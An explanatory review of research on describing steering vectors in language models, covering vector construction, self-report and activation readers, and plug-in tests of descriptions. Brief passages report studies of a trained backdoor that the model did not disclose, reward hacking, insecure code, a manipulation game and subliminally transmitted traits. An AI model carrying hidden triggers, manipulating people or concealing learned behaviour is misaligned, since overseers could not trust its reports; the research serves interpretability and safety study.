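# Why a model fails to describe a steering vector: competing explanations and the controls that separate them

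## Steering vectors, their descriptions, and what counts as a failed description

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. The user's prompt and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. A suitable vector can make a model bring up weddings whatever the topic, or finish a hostile sentence with a declaration of love. Researchers build some vectors from examples of a behaviour they can already name. Others come from an optimisation process without a label, and researchers then have to work out what they do and describe it. Sometimes they can't find a description, or the one they find turns out to be wrong.

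When a model fails to describe a steering vector, the behaviour the vector produces may have no description in language, but at least four other explanations would also account for the failure. Telling them apart requires being clear about what the vector is, what produced the description, and how anyone checked it.

### Activations and the steering formula

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token position the model holds a vector called an activation, which has 1,600 numbers in the older model GPT-2-XL. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a prediction of the next token.

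Since the layers pass on their results by addition, an experimenter can add something between two of them. If h is the activation at a chosen layer, steering replaces it with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, a single number, is the steering strength. The later layers then carry on from h' as they would from any other activation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, tried this on GPT-2-XL with a vector for weddings. At the best layer, more than 90 percent of the completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2 percent without the vector.

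The value of α means little without the length of v, because a long v with a small α gives the same push as a short v with a large one. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides v by its length and sets α to a chosen multiple of the average length of the model's activations. A multiple of 0.5 would move each activation by half that average, whatever the vector. Many papers do not do this, so a strength of 4 can be a very different intervention in two different papers.

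Steering, which changes a model's activations, is one of several ways to adapt a trained model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares it with fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. The comparison with prompting matters most here, because judging a description of a steering vector largely means asking whether a change to the input can reproduce the vector's effect.

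### Ways of building a vector

Ostermann and colleagues sort steering methods into three families, which they call difference, optimization and dictionary.

The difference method is the simplest. The researcher collects texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not, runs the model on both, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on texts with the behaviour) − (mean activation on texts without it)

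Turner and colleagues needed only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", while *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over many examples. When the texts come in matched pairs, subtracting within each pair and averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting the averages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. Hiramatsu and colleagues instead pool every token of every response, so longer responses count for more.

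A vector of this kind is labeled according to the texts someone chose to build it, so the label may not describe everything in the vector. When Hiramatsu and colleagues subtract activations on general instructions from activations on biomedical questions, v includes everything that differs on average between the two collections, including differences nobody intended.

Gradient training starts from the desired output. The researcher freezes the model and adjusts only v, step by step, until the model assigns high probability to chosen text. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) recounts the work that gave steering vectors their name, in which a vector counted as a steering vector for a sentence only if adding it made the model produce exactly that sentence. In an early version, which used a type of network older than the transformer, such vectors could make the model reproduce up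 to 28 randomly drawn tokens almost perfectly. A vector like that expresses no concept, but a list of the tokens describes it exactly.

Later work trains v on behaviours. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) trains it to raise the probability of wanted completions and lower that of unwanted ones, in order to suppress reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). It uses only 108 examples, although *COLD-Steer* (2026) criticises this sort of end-to-end training for needing many labelled examples. The procedure doesn't refer to any concept. It rewards any direction that shifts the probabilities of those completions, so the direction may or may not match something a person would name.

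The dictionary method takes v from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. In symbols, the SAE computes a list of mostly zero coefficients f(x) from an activation x and rebuilds x as

x̂ = W f(x) + b

Each column of the matrix W is a direction in activation space and can serve as v. A combination of several columns can also serve as v. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes methods that compare how strongly each direction responds to texts with and without the behaviour, keep the directions with the largest differences, and sum them.

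These directions often come with descriptions, usually written by a language model that has looked at the texts on which each direction is most active. Such a description covers what activates the direction, but not necessarily what happens when an experimenter adds the direction to the model's activations. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found with steering tests that descriptions of this sort miss the effect on the model's output. The information given to the describer therefore affects what the description captures.

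### What each describer has to work from

A describer is whatever puts the vector into words. There are three kinds in use, and they work from quite different material.

The steered model can itself describe the vector. The experimenter adds v, asks the model about its own state or behaviour, and treats the answer as a self-report. In concept injection, the protocol of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector represents a known concept, so the experimenter can mark the answer right or wrong. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises the protocol as asking whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. A model can answer the first question correctly and the second incorrectly. The model receives only the sum h', not v separately, and v is still acting on the model as it writes its answer.

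An activation reader is a second model that researchers have trained to take an activation as input and write text about it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give theirs a prompt with a layer number, one placeholder token for each vector, and a question in plain English. At each placeholder, early in the reader's own stack of layers, they add the vector after rescaling it:

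h_i' = h_i + ‖h_i‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h_i is the reader's activation at the placeholder and the double bars denote length. The design accepts ordinary activations, differences between activations and SAE directions, so a steering vector is a valid input. But dividing by ‖v‖ removes the vector's length, so the reader gets the same input whether the experimenter steered at strength 1 or strength 10, even if the steered model behaved quite differently at the two settings. The reader also gets none of the text that the steered model wrote. Much the same is true of the natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which are trained by having one model describe an activation and another rebuild it from the description.

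The third option is to have an outside model compare outputs. Hiramatsu and colleagues steer a model on 10 general instructions, then give a stronger language model the steered and unsteered replies and ask it to infer what changed. This describer works directly from the model's behaviour but has no access to activations, so it can only report effects that appear in the replies, for the instructions and steering strength that were chosen.

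### The plug-in test and gap closed

Any of these describers can produce a fluent, confident description that may be wrong, so each description needs to be checked. The following sections repeatedly use a check called plug-in evaluation, which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the vector that represents it until the word produced a behaviour such as flattery or one-sentence answers. This vector is not a steering vector in the usual sense. They then asked the model what the word meant, replaced the word in the prompt with the model's definition, and measured whether the behaviour persisted.

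The same test applies to a steering vector. The experimenter gives the description to the unsteered model as an instruction and scores the replies for the target, meaning the behaviour that the vector produces or that its builders meant it to produce. In practice the description goes before the user's request. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), for example, puts an instruction to mention programming constructs before a question about how to make a cake.

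The result needs a scale with two fixed points: the unsteered model's score with no description (the baseline) and the steered model's score. The share of the distance between them that the description covers is the gap closed:

gap closed = (score with description − baseline) / (score with vector − baseline)

In an example with invented numbers, a judge rates replies from 1 to 10 for how wrong they are. The unsteered model scores 1.3, the steered model 7.6, and the unsteered model with the description in its prompt 4.0. The description closes (4.0 − 1.3) / (7.6 − 1.3) = 2.7 / 6.3, or about 43 percent, of the gap between the unsteered and steered models.

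The outer two figures match a pair in Hewitt and colleagues' data for a word that makes a small Google model answer incorrectly, but in their data 7.6 is the average score of the training examples. They divide by the distance from the baseline to the training examples' score, while the scale defined above uses the distance from the baseline to the trained word's score. The two distances are usually close, but they differ when the word falls short of its examples. Their word for long answers closed only 36 percent of the distance to the training examples' score, and its description closed 39 percent, so the description looks poor on their scale and complete on the one defined above.

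The formula also works for a target that lowers a score, such as shorter answers, because both differences change sign. A value above 100 percent means that the description has a larger effect than the vector, and a negative value means that it shifts the model in the opposite direction. When the vector has little effect, the denominator is small and the ratio becomes unstable. For example, with a baseline of 1.3 and a steered score of 1.8, an error of 0.2 in the judge's rating of the described replies changes the gap closed by 40 percentage points. No value is a natural pass mark, so an experimenter who says that a description failed should state the threshold they chose.

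Hiramatsu and colleagues score their descriptions by steering the model on fresh instructions and having a judge rate, from 0 to 2, how well each steered reply fits the description. This measures whether the description is true of the replies, while the plug-in test measures whether giving the description as an instruction is enough to produce them. For example, "Replies in English sentences" would be true of nearly every steered reply from an English-speaking chatbot, but would change nothing as an instruction.

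### Three outcomes that pass for failure

Suppose a vector makes a model talk about weddings, and a researcher reports that the describer failed. The describer may have given no description, either because the steered model replied that it noticed nothing unusual or because the activation reader returned something too vague to test. It may have given a wrong description, such as "the ocean". Or it may have given a plausible one, such as "talks about celebrations and family", that closed only 20 percent of the gap when the unsteered model received it as an instruction.

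A report should distinguish between a missing description, a wrong one, and a plausible one that scores low, because they call for different follow-up. A missing description leaves no words to test and reflects the describer at least as much as the vector. Researchers can recognise a wrong description only if they have another way to know what the vector represents, either because they built it from a known concept or because they read the steered replies. An odd description is not necessarily wrong, since Hewitt and colleagues found descriptions that seem unrelated to the behaviour and yet produce it. A plausible description with a low score is the hardest to interpret. The description may be wrong or incomplete, or it may be right and the unsteered model may be unable to follow it or may refuse to.

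Five explanations compete to account for these outcomes:

- An ineffable target: no adequate wording exists, where "adequate" means that the wording would close most of the gap in a plug-in test. Other senses of the word, such as letting a person recognise the behaviour, give different claims.
- A weak describer: adequate wording exists and the describer did not find it. Another describer, or the same one with a better question, might.
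- Activations outside the normal range: at the chosen strength, h' is unlike anything the model met in training, so the behaviour, or the self-report, comes partly from a disrupted model and not from whatever v represents.
- Several effects: the vector changes more than one thing, and a description that names one of them leaves the rest out.
- A description that is correct but too coarse: it names the right general kind of behaviour and omits the detail that the unsteered model would need to reproduce it.

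More than one of these explanations can apply to the same vector. A vector could have two effects, one visible only at high strength, and a weak describer could name the other too generally to pass the plug-in test. Evidence for one explanation is therefore not automatically evidence against the others. For example, showing that a describer is weak does not rule out that the target is also ineffable.

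## Measured cases in which descriptions worked and failed

Hewitt and colleagues ran the plug-in test on seven behaviours, each with its own trained word. Most of the descriptions worked, one clearly failed, and whether another worked depends on which denominator is used.

### How a trained word resembles a steering vector

When a transformer reads a prompt, it first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and the first layer takes these vectors as its input. Hewitt and colleagues worked with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and started each new word from a copy of an existing word's embedding. If e₀ is that starting embedding and e the trained one, the first layer receives

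e = e₀ + (e − e₀)

wherever the new word occurs. This is the steering formula with v = e − e₀ and a strength of 1, applied before the first layer. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's own summary of the work, puts word training and steering in the same family of methods.

A trained word still differs from a steering vector in ways that matter for description. A steering vector is usually added partway through the model, often at every token position. The trained word enters at the bottom of the model, at one position, and affects the rest of the text only because later positions can read from it. An earlier position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), points out that if the word is absent from the prompt, the model's output is identical to the original's. Hewitt and colleagues also trained the word in the request "Give me a ___ answer",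 where the grammar already marks it as an adjective that applies to answers. An experimenter can ask the model what the word means, whereas a steering vector comes with no word to ask about. Self-report should therefore be easier for a trained word, and success with one may not carry over to vectors added in the middle of the model.

### Seven concepts and their scores

For each concept, Hewitt and colleagues took 700 questions from LIMA, a public set of varied questions, and had a stronger language model answer each one three times with an instruction attached, such as "Be as verbose as possible." Training pushed Gemma towards these answers and away from its default ones whenever the new word appeared. They then tested the word on 100 other questions. They counted words or sentences for three concepts and measured the share of words that were "like" for a fourth. For flattery, refusals and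 wrong answers, Gemini-2.5-Pro rated the replies from 1 to 10.

They obtained descriptions in two ways. First, they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word and substituted each one for it. Second, they gave Gemma a twelve-item questionnaire, with questions such as what such responses are like or what instruction would cause them. Gemma answered it with the new word in the prompt, and answered an almost identical set of questions without it. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then condensed the two transcripts into a single instruction, so the long descriptions are partly Gemma's self-report and partly Gemini's work.

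The table's first four percentage columns use Hewitt and colleagues' own scale, which divides by the gap between Gemma's default answers and the training answers. The last column, calculated from their raw scores, divides the long description's effect by the trained word's effect.

| Concept | Trained word | Long description | Most common synonym | Best synonym | Long description as share of the word's effect |
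|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% | 105% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% | 104% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| Use "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% | 31% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% | 97% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% | 80% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% | 123% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% | 91% |

The synonyms did much worse than the long descriptions, although a few odd ones did shift the behaviour (asking for an "unrivaled" answer produced some flattery). Part of the reason seems to be the word that training started from, which was "accurate" for the long, short and single-sentence concepts and "single" for the other four. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for synonyms of the use-"like" word, Gemma listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". For the wrong-answer word it gave "small",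 "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro", and for the short-text word "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Gemma apparently still treated the trained words partly as their starting words, even though they now had very different effects on its answers. The starting words were not entirely neutral either, since asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27 percent of the short-text gap by itself.

### The "like" failure

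The clearest failure in the table is the description of the trained word that makes Gemma overuse "like". About 0.3 percent of the words in Gemma's ordinary answers are "like". The trained word raised this to 9.3 percent, slightly above the rate in the training answers, while the long description raised it to only 3.1 percent.

That description specifies a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" and short sentences that break ideas into their smallest parts. It also lists "like" as one of several informal fillers. None of the twelve questionnaire answers mentions that the word calls for frequent use of "like", though many of them are full of it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini-2.5-Flash noticed this pattern in Gemma's answers and added it to the description. If they are right, the useful part of the description came from another model reading the outputs, and the self-report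 contributed mostly traces of "single".

However, a good description of the "like" target did exist, because the stronger model wrote the training answers after reading the instruction "In your answer, use the word 'like' as much as possible." All seven targets can be described in this sense, since each has a written instruction that leads a capable model to produce the answers that define the target. The describer missed the instruction for "like", so its low score there cannot show that the target is impossible to describe.

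Hewitt and colleagues give no score for Gemma itself on that sentence, but another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that Gemma would follow it well. Instead of training a word, they put ten examples of each behaviour in the prompt. On the "like" concept, Gemma closed 13 percent of the gap, against 140 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 83 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro. A small model that struggles to copy a behaviour from examples may also struggle to produce it on request. In that case, even a perfect description would score low because of the model that received it.

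Their second set of concepts, from the steering benchmark AxBench, comes closer to this missing comparison. It includes references to islands and different forms of the word "write". Gemma wrote the training answers after reading the concept in its prompt, so the scores of those answers measure how well a written description works in the same model. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, the description scored 1.92 for islands and the trained word 1.89. For "write" the scores were 1.76 and 1.78. The largest difference was for payments and salaries, where the description scored 1.72 and the trained word 1.54. Without the concept in the prompt, Gemma scored between 0 and 0.4. For these five concepts, an English phrase worked about as well as a trained vector. However, Hewitt and colleagues give no self-reports for the five words, so it is unclear whether Gemma could have produced the phrases.

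### A score above 100 percent

By contrast, the description of the wrong-answer concept scored 127 percent, higher than both the trained word and the training answers. The judge's average wrongness ratings were 7.6 for the training answers, 7.8 for the trained word and 9.3 for the description.

The instruction behind the training answers asked for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. The description instead asks for replies with misspellings and no complete sentences, often a single random word from a short list or a random string of characters, and sometimes a refusal to engage. Such replies are certainly wrong, so a judge who rates only wrongness will score them highly. But a random string of characters is a different behaviour from a confident false claim about history. The description may have closed the gap by producing a different behaviour from the one in the training answers,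 and the score cannot show whether it did.

The refusal description, which scored 76 percent, is even stranger. It begins with a condition about a placeholder in the user's input, followed by a recommendation to use repeated characters such as the letter f. How well it worked is a reason to read descriptions as well as score them.

### Which gap to divide by

The two scales differ most on the long-text row. Gemma's default answers averaged 778 words and the training answers 1,512. The word raised Gemma's average to about 1,046, and the description raised it to 1,061.

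Let b be the baseline score, t the score of the training answers, w the score with the trained word, and d the score with the description. The two scales are then related by

(d − b)/(w − b) = [(d − b)/(t − b)] ÷ [(w − b)/(t − b)]

so the description's percentage on their scale, divided by the word's percentage, gives the share of the word's effect. The average rises from 83 to 91 percent, and nearly all of the rise comes from the long-text row. With a pass mark of 50 percent, two descriptions fail on their scale and only the "like" description fails on the other. With a pass mark of 80 percent, their scale adds refusal to the failures, while on the other scale refusal sits almost exactly on the line.

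Dividing a description's effect by the training gap measures whether the description conveys the concept the researchers intended. Dividing by the word's effect measures whether it reproduces what the word does. The second scale suits steering vectors better, since many have no training answers to compare with, but it makes the description of a weak vector look good. When Hewitt and colleagues trained the words with a simpler objective that only raised the probability of the wanted answers, the "like" word closed 30 percent of the training gap. A description that closed 32 percent, as the failed one above did, would count as complete for that weaker word. Reporting w and t alongside any percentage avoids the problem.

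### Steering vectors that make a model describe its own behaviour

Besides trained words, models have correctly described vectors added inside them, in work on out-of-context reasoning. In these experiments, a model learns from examples of a pattern that no example states, and then answers questions about the pattern itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma 3 12B and such tasks from earlier studies. In one, the model learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, and then had to identify its own attitude to risk. In another, it learned distances and directions between real cities and a codename such as "City 12345", and then had to name the hidden city. In a third, it saw inputs and outputs of a Python function, for example f(x) = 3x + 2, under a meaningless name, and had to describe the function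 in words and in code.

Wang and colleagues began with ordinary fine-tuning by LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W in place and trains a small correction to it. Leaving out a scaling constant, a layer that computed Wx now computes

(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

where A and B are thin matrices and their shared inner dimension is called the rank. The fine-tuned layer thus adds the vector BAx to its usual output. At rank 1, Ax is a single number, so the added vector always lies along the one column of B and only its size and sign depend on the input. At the rank of 64 that Wang and colleagues used, BAx could point in many directions depending on the text.

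In practice, the vector that the adapter added hardly varied. The researchers trained an adapter on one layer and collected the added vectors at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They compared all pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ignoring sign, the similarities were almost always close to 1, even between the two texts. The fine-tuning had in effect learned a steering vector. Extracting the common direction and adding it to the unmodified model reproduced part of the effect on the function task, with more variable results than the adapter.

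They also trained vectors directly, without the adapter. For the risk task, they added the vector at the last token before the answer. For the city and function tasks, they added it only at the codename, much as Hewitt and colleagues did with their new word. In all the tasks without a hidden trigger, the trained vectors matched or beat the LoRA versions on tests of whether the model could identify what it had learned. *Interim Research Report*, an earlier account of the same project, noted that steering worked about equally well for questions about behaviour and questions about awareness of it. This may mean that the model needs no separate mechanism for self-description, because a vector that pushes towards risk raises the probability of both risky choices and the word "risky" when the model answers a question about itself.

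The vector itself was a poor guide to the description, because quite different vectors can deserve the same one. The *Interim Research Report* gives a cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a safety vector trained directly and the one taken from the LoRA adapter. In the function task, Wang and colleagues found that vectors trained for the same function from different random starting points had low similarity to one another. These vectors were also very different from the obvious candidate, the activations on the function's real name minus those on its codename.

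Wang and colleagues also tried the logit lens, which needs no questions. It treats a vector as if it were the output of the last layer and lists the tokens the vector promotes most. For the safety vector taken from the adapter, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions" and words for reduction in several languages. For the Tokyo vector, the list began with "teger" and a rare Chinese character, and it had no visible connection to the city. "Tokyo" would have been a complete description, so the logit lens was at fault in that case.

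Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the tests to two further behaviours, writing insecure code and playing Make Me Say, a game in which the model manipulates its partner into saying a secret word before the model says it. They used models with 9, 27 and 32 billion parameters and a rank-1 adapter on a single layer. They then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, either extracted from its activations or trained directly. The table gives the share of replies they classified as self-aware, meaning that the model correctly reported its learned behaviour.

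| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

These figures are weaker evidence of description than they look. Many of the questions include the answer as an option, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" or a list of ten words that includes "ring". Others ask for a number on a scale or a definition of the secret word. A vector that makes the word "insecure" more likely will help with such questions even if the model could not have produced the description unprompted. Similarly, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as right when the model's most probable next token was correct. Neither team gave the model's answer to an unsteered model to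 see whether it produced the behaviour.

Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether any strong vector would make a model admit to a behaviour. When they applied vectors trained on insecure code to the risk questions, only 10 to 11 percent of replies counted as self-aware. When they applied the risk vectors to the code questions, 18 to 22 percent did. The vectors for the two behaviours were also close to perpendicular in most comparisons. The correct reports therefore depended on the particular vector, and the model was not just agreeing with whatever the question implied.

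### A backdoor that the steered model did not report

In one task, Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose riskily when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safely otherwise, a pattern called a backdoor. Although the vector was the same every time and always added at the last token, the model behaved correctly on almost every new example of the same kind, with and without the trigger. But when they asked it whether it had a backdoor, it did worse than the original model. The LoRA version also failed. The study that introduced the task had reported some success, and *Interim Research Report* suggests that this was chance, or that Gemma 3 is too small.

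"Takes risks when the trigger is present" is an adequate description for any reader, so the failure again lies with the describer. But the mechanism that Wang and colleagues propose suggests why self-report could be harder here. In a transformer, each position forms a query, a vector that determines which earlier positions it reads from. The trigger's tokens may already carry information that leans towards risk, and the steering vector may only change the last token's query so that it reads them. When Wang and colleagues restored the original model's queries at all layers and kept the steering vector in place, the trigger lost its effect. This supports their account, though the evidence is preliminary. If they are right, the vector changes which tokens the model reads, and the content that a person would describe is in the prompt.

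The finding that fine-tuning amounts to a single vector also has limits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) compared a single optimised steering vector with models fine-tuned on another model's outputs. On inputs like those in training, the vector did about as well as the fine-tuned model, or slightly better. On counts from 11 to 15, which the training data left out, a model with fine-tuned attention layers got 11.1 percent right, while the steering vector got none. For a capability like this, even a perfect description of the vector would not fully describe the fine-tuned model.

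### Vectors recovered from number sequences

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tested description on vectors not built from readable examples. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs look unrelated to the trait. They first trained a steering vector to make a model produce a particular word or phrase, such as "owl" or "AI is superior to humans". They then had the steered model write sequences of three-digit numbers, discarded any reply that contained anything else, and trained a new vector on the numbers alone.

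The fresh vector was often close to the original, and Morgulis and Hewitt write that it leads the model to verbalise the hidden bias. They added the recovered vector at strengths from 0 to 10 and asked the model short neutral questions such as "Who are you?" GPT-4o then guessed from all the replies what the vector encoded, so this was not self-report in the sense used here. At some middling strength, the steered model often just repeated the phrase. With the vector for a false claim about Barack Obama, the model answered a neutral question by repeatedly stating that he is the CEO of Apple, which left GPT-4o little to infer.

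A judge compared each guess with the original phrase on a scale from 0 to 3. With the DeepSeek model, eight of the nine animals and five of the eight longer phrases scored 3.00. "Everything is hopeless and the world is going to end" scored 1.50. A closer match between the recovered and original vectors did not always mean a better description. The owl vector had a similarity of 0.589 to its original and scored 3.00, while the vector for normalising self-harm had a similarity of 0.871 and scored 2.25. Because every target started as a phrase, the experiment could not have found a vector that no phrase describes. Morgulis and Hewitt caution that some steering vectors may not correspond to any clean word or phrase, but they give no example.

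Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used similar data but a different describer. They trained a block of 128 vectors to fit the number sequences, putting it where a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) would go, and then asked the same model to repeat its system prompt. The model often gave a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant", so they built the text up sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predicted the numbers. When the numbers came from a model that had been told in its prompt to love a certain animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the animal. With the recovered prompts as instructions, the model named that animal 88 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the original prompt and 4 percent for an empty one, which closes about 89 percent of the gap between the two. An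 earlier method, in which the model also verbalises trained vectors but without the sentence-by-sentence search, named the animal in 7 of 20 runs. Methods that search for text directly never named it.

The same procedure was much less reliable when the animal preference came from a steering vector, even though the target, a fondness for owls or cats, was just as easy to state. In roughly a third of all these runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but rejected it because a more generic prompt predicted the number sequences better. Hu and colleagues attribute this to prompts being less expressive than changes inside the model, so a prompt can only approximate such a change. The vector may also have changed the numbers in ways unrelated to animals, in which case the generic prompt described the data better even though it described the target less well.

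## First explanation: the target cannot be put into words

Hu and colleagues thought that a prompt can only approximate a change made inside the model. If so, some vectors may produce behaviour that no description can reproduce, however good the describer is. One general reason to expect this is that a steering vector can take any value in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while a prompt must be a string of tokens from a fixed list.

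However, a target can be ineffable in at least three senses, and each needs its own evidence:

- No understandable wording: nobody can write a description of the behaviour that a person would understand.
- No working prompt: no text of any kind, including gibberish, makes the unsteered model behave as the steered model does.
- No matching states: no text gives the unsteered model the same activations as the steered model.

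A prompt that reproduced the steered activations exactly would also reproduce the replies, because the later layers compute the replies from those activations. So if no prompt produces the behaviour, no prompt reproduces the activations either. But a prompt may reproduce the replies without reproducing the activations, since different activations can lead to the same reply. Whether a prompt works is also separate from whether people can understand it, because a model may fail to follow a description that is clear to a person, or respond to text that means nothing to one.

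### Concepts without a human word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, argues that people lack words for some of what AI systems have learned. Its premise is that humans and machines share some concepts, but each has some that the other lacks. One of its examples is a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suppose that the move followed a general pattern that nobody has yet identified.

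Their other example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person. Researchers extracted concepts from it that human players did not have and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles. So people can learn a concept that is missing from human vocabulary, but the grandmasters' success does not establish that anyone could write these concepts down.

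Larger models already share more concepts with people than smaller ones did, so one could object that the gap will close as models improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect it to widen once machines surpass people at a task, because people cannot yet do what the machine does. They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's reply, and nobody can yet explain why.

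They concede, though, that it may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary language, even if the description is long and cumbersome, and this is the point that matters most for steering vectors. They argue that without a short word, people cannot easily refer to the concept or combine it with others, just as people would struggle to talk about houseboats if they had to define "house" every time. The problem they describe is a missing word, and a paragraph can make up for that. This also fits the seven-concept results, where the long descriptions did far better than single synonyms.

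Their closest practical example of a machine concept is a word for what Gemma rates as a good answer. They had Gemma answer each question several times and rate its own answers, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for one that was "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when asked for one that was "extremely not" this word. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma tends to give everything a 4. For a tiramisu recipe, the positive request produced effusive, richly worded text and the negative one produced a refusal.

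No one had written an instruction for this target beforehand, but "answers that Gemma rates highly" describes it in plain words. The phrase identifies the concept without explaining what such answers are like, and the paper distinguishes referring to a concept from understanding it. Reading the outputs then provided the start of an explanation.

Clear examples of indescribable behaviour are also scarce for a practical reason. To compute the gap closed, an experimenter has to score the target, using either a rule (count the sentences) or a judge with written instructions (rate how flattering this is). Both already describe the target in words, so an experiment built this way cannot reveal a behaviour that nobody can describe. Hu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by scoring prompts on how well they predicted the number sequences, which requires no name for the trait.

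### A synonym that works only for machines

A word can also affect a model in ways that its meaning would not lead a person to expect. Hewitt and colleagues noticed this with the word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for ten synonyms, its output wrongly identified the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "no", "absence", "void" and "lack".

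They then removed the trained word and asked the ordinary model questions followed by "Give me a lack answer." Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so by the measure used for the seven concepts, "lack" closed 65 percent of the gap ((42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2)). When asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma gave little more than a list of ingredients and the word "Repeat".

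The effect also appeared in Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much stronger model than Gemma. When Hewitt and colleagues asked it for "lack" answers, its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemini was not trained on the new word Gemma had learned, so the effect must come from something both models had learned about the English word or about requests of this form. Both models come from Google, however, and the researchers do not report the test on another developer's model. They call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms. Another is "identical", a synonym for the word trained to produce short answers. Asking for an "identical" answer cut Gemma's average reply from 787 words to 381.

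Suppose the describer reports that a steering vector produces "lack" answers. This description would pass a plug-in test with a threshold of 50 percent, but a person who read it would be unlikely to predict one-sentence replies. The plug-in test therefore cannot show that people would understand a description. A person has to read it, and ideally other people should try to use it to tell steered replies from unsteered ones. Hewitt and colleagues relied on their own sense that "lack" was an odd choice, but in hindsight a "lack answer" could mean an answer that lacks detail.

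The target can be put into words. "Answer in one sentence" describes it well, and the long description worked as well as the trained word. Evidence that a target has no understandable wording would be a vector for which words like "lack" work but every intelligible description fails, and Hewitt and colleagues did not find one.

### Targets that prompts fail to reproduce

Showing that a behaviour has no working prompt is much harder, because the claim covers every possible text. Failed prompts can make the claim more plausible but cannot prove it. The best candidate for such a behaviour in Hewitt and colleagues' work is a concept they call "likely", which describes answers that have a higher probability than a reference answer under a stronger model.

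They took questions from LIMA, had Gemini-2.5-Flash write a reference answer to each, and sampled many more answers from Gemini. An answer counted as likely if its average log-probability per byte under Gemini was at least 0.03 higher than the reference answer's. Averaging over bytes keeps long answers from being penalized for their length. They trained a word for "likely" together with words for "short" and "numerical", where "numerical" means containing more numbers. The three goals were meant to conflict, since shorter answers usually contain fewer numbers.

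For comparison, they gave Gemma five training examples in the prompt, a method known as few-shot prompting. On new questions, 28 percent of the answers that Gemma gave after this prompt met the "likely" criterion, against 67 percent with the trained word. This looks like a behaviour that a vector can produce and a prompt mostly cannot. But Hewitt and colleagues also recorded how often the answers were likely when they had asked for something else:

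| Request | Likely answers, few-shot prompt | Likely answers, trained words |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 28% | 67% |
| Short | 52% | 72% |
| Short and likely | 61% | 74% |
| Numerical and likely | 11% | 24% |

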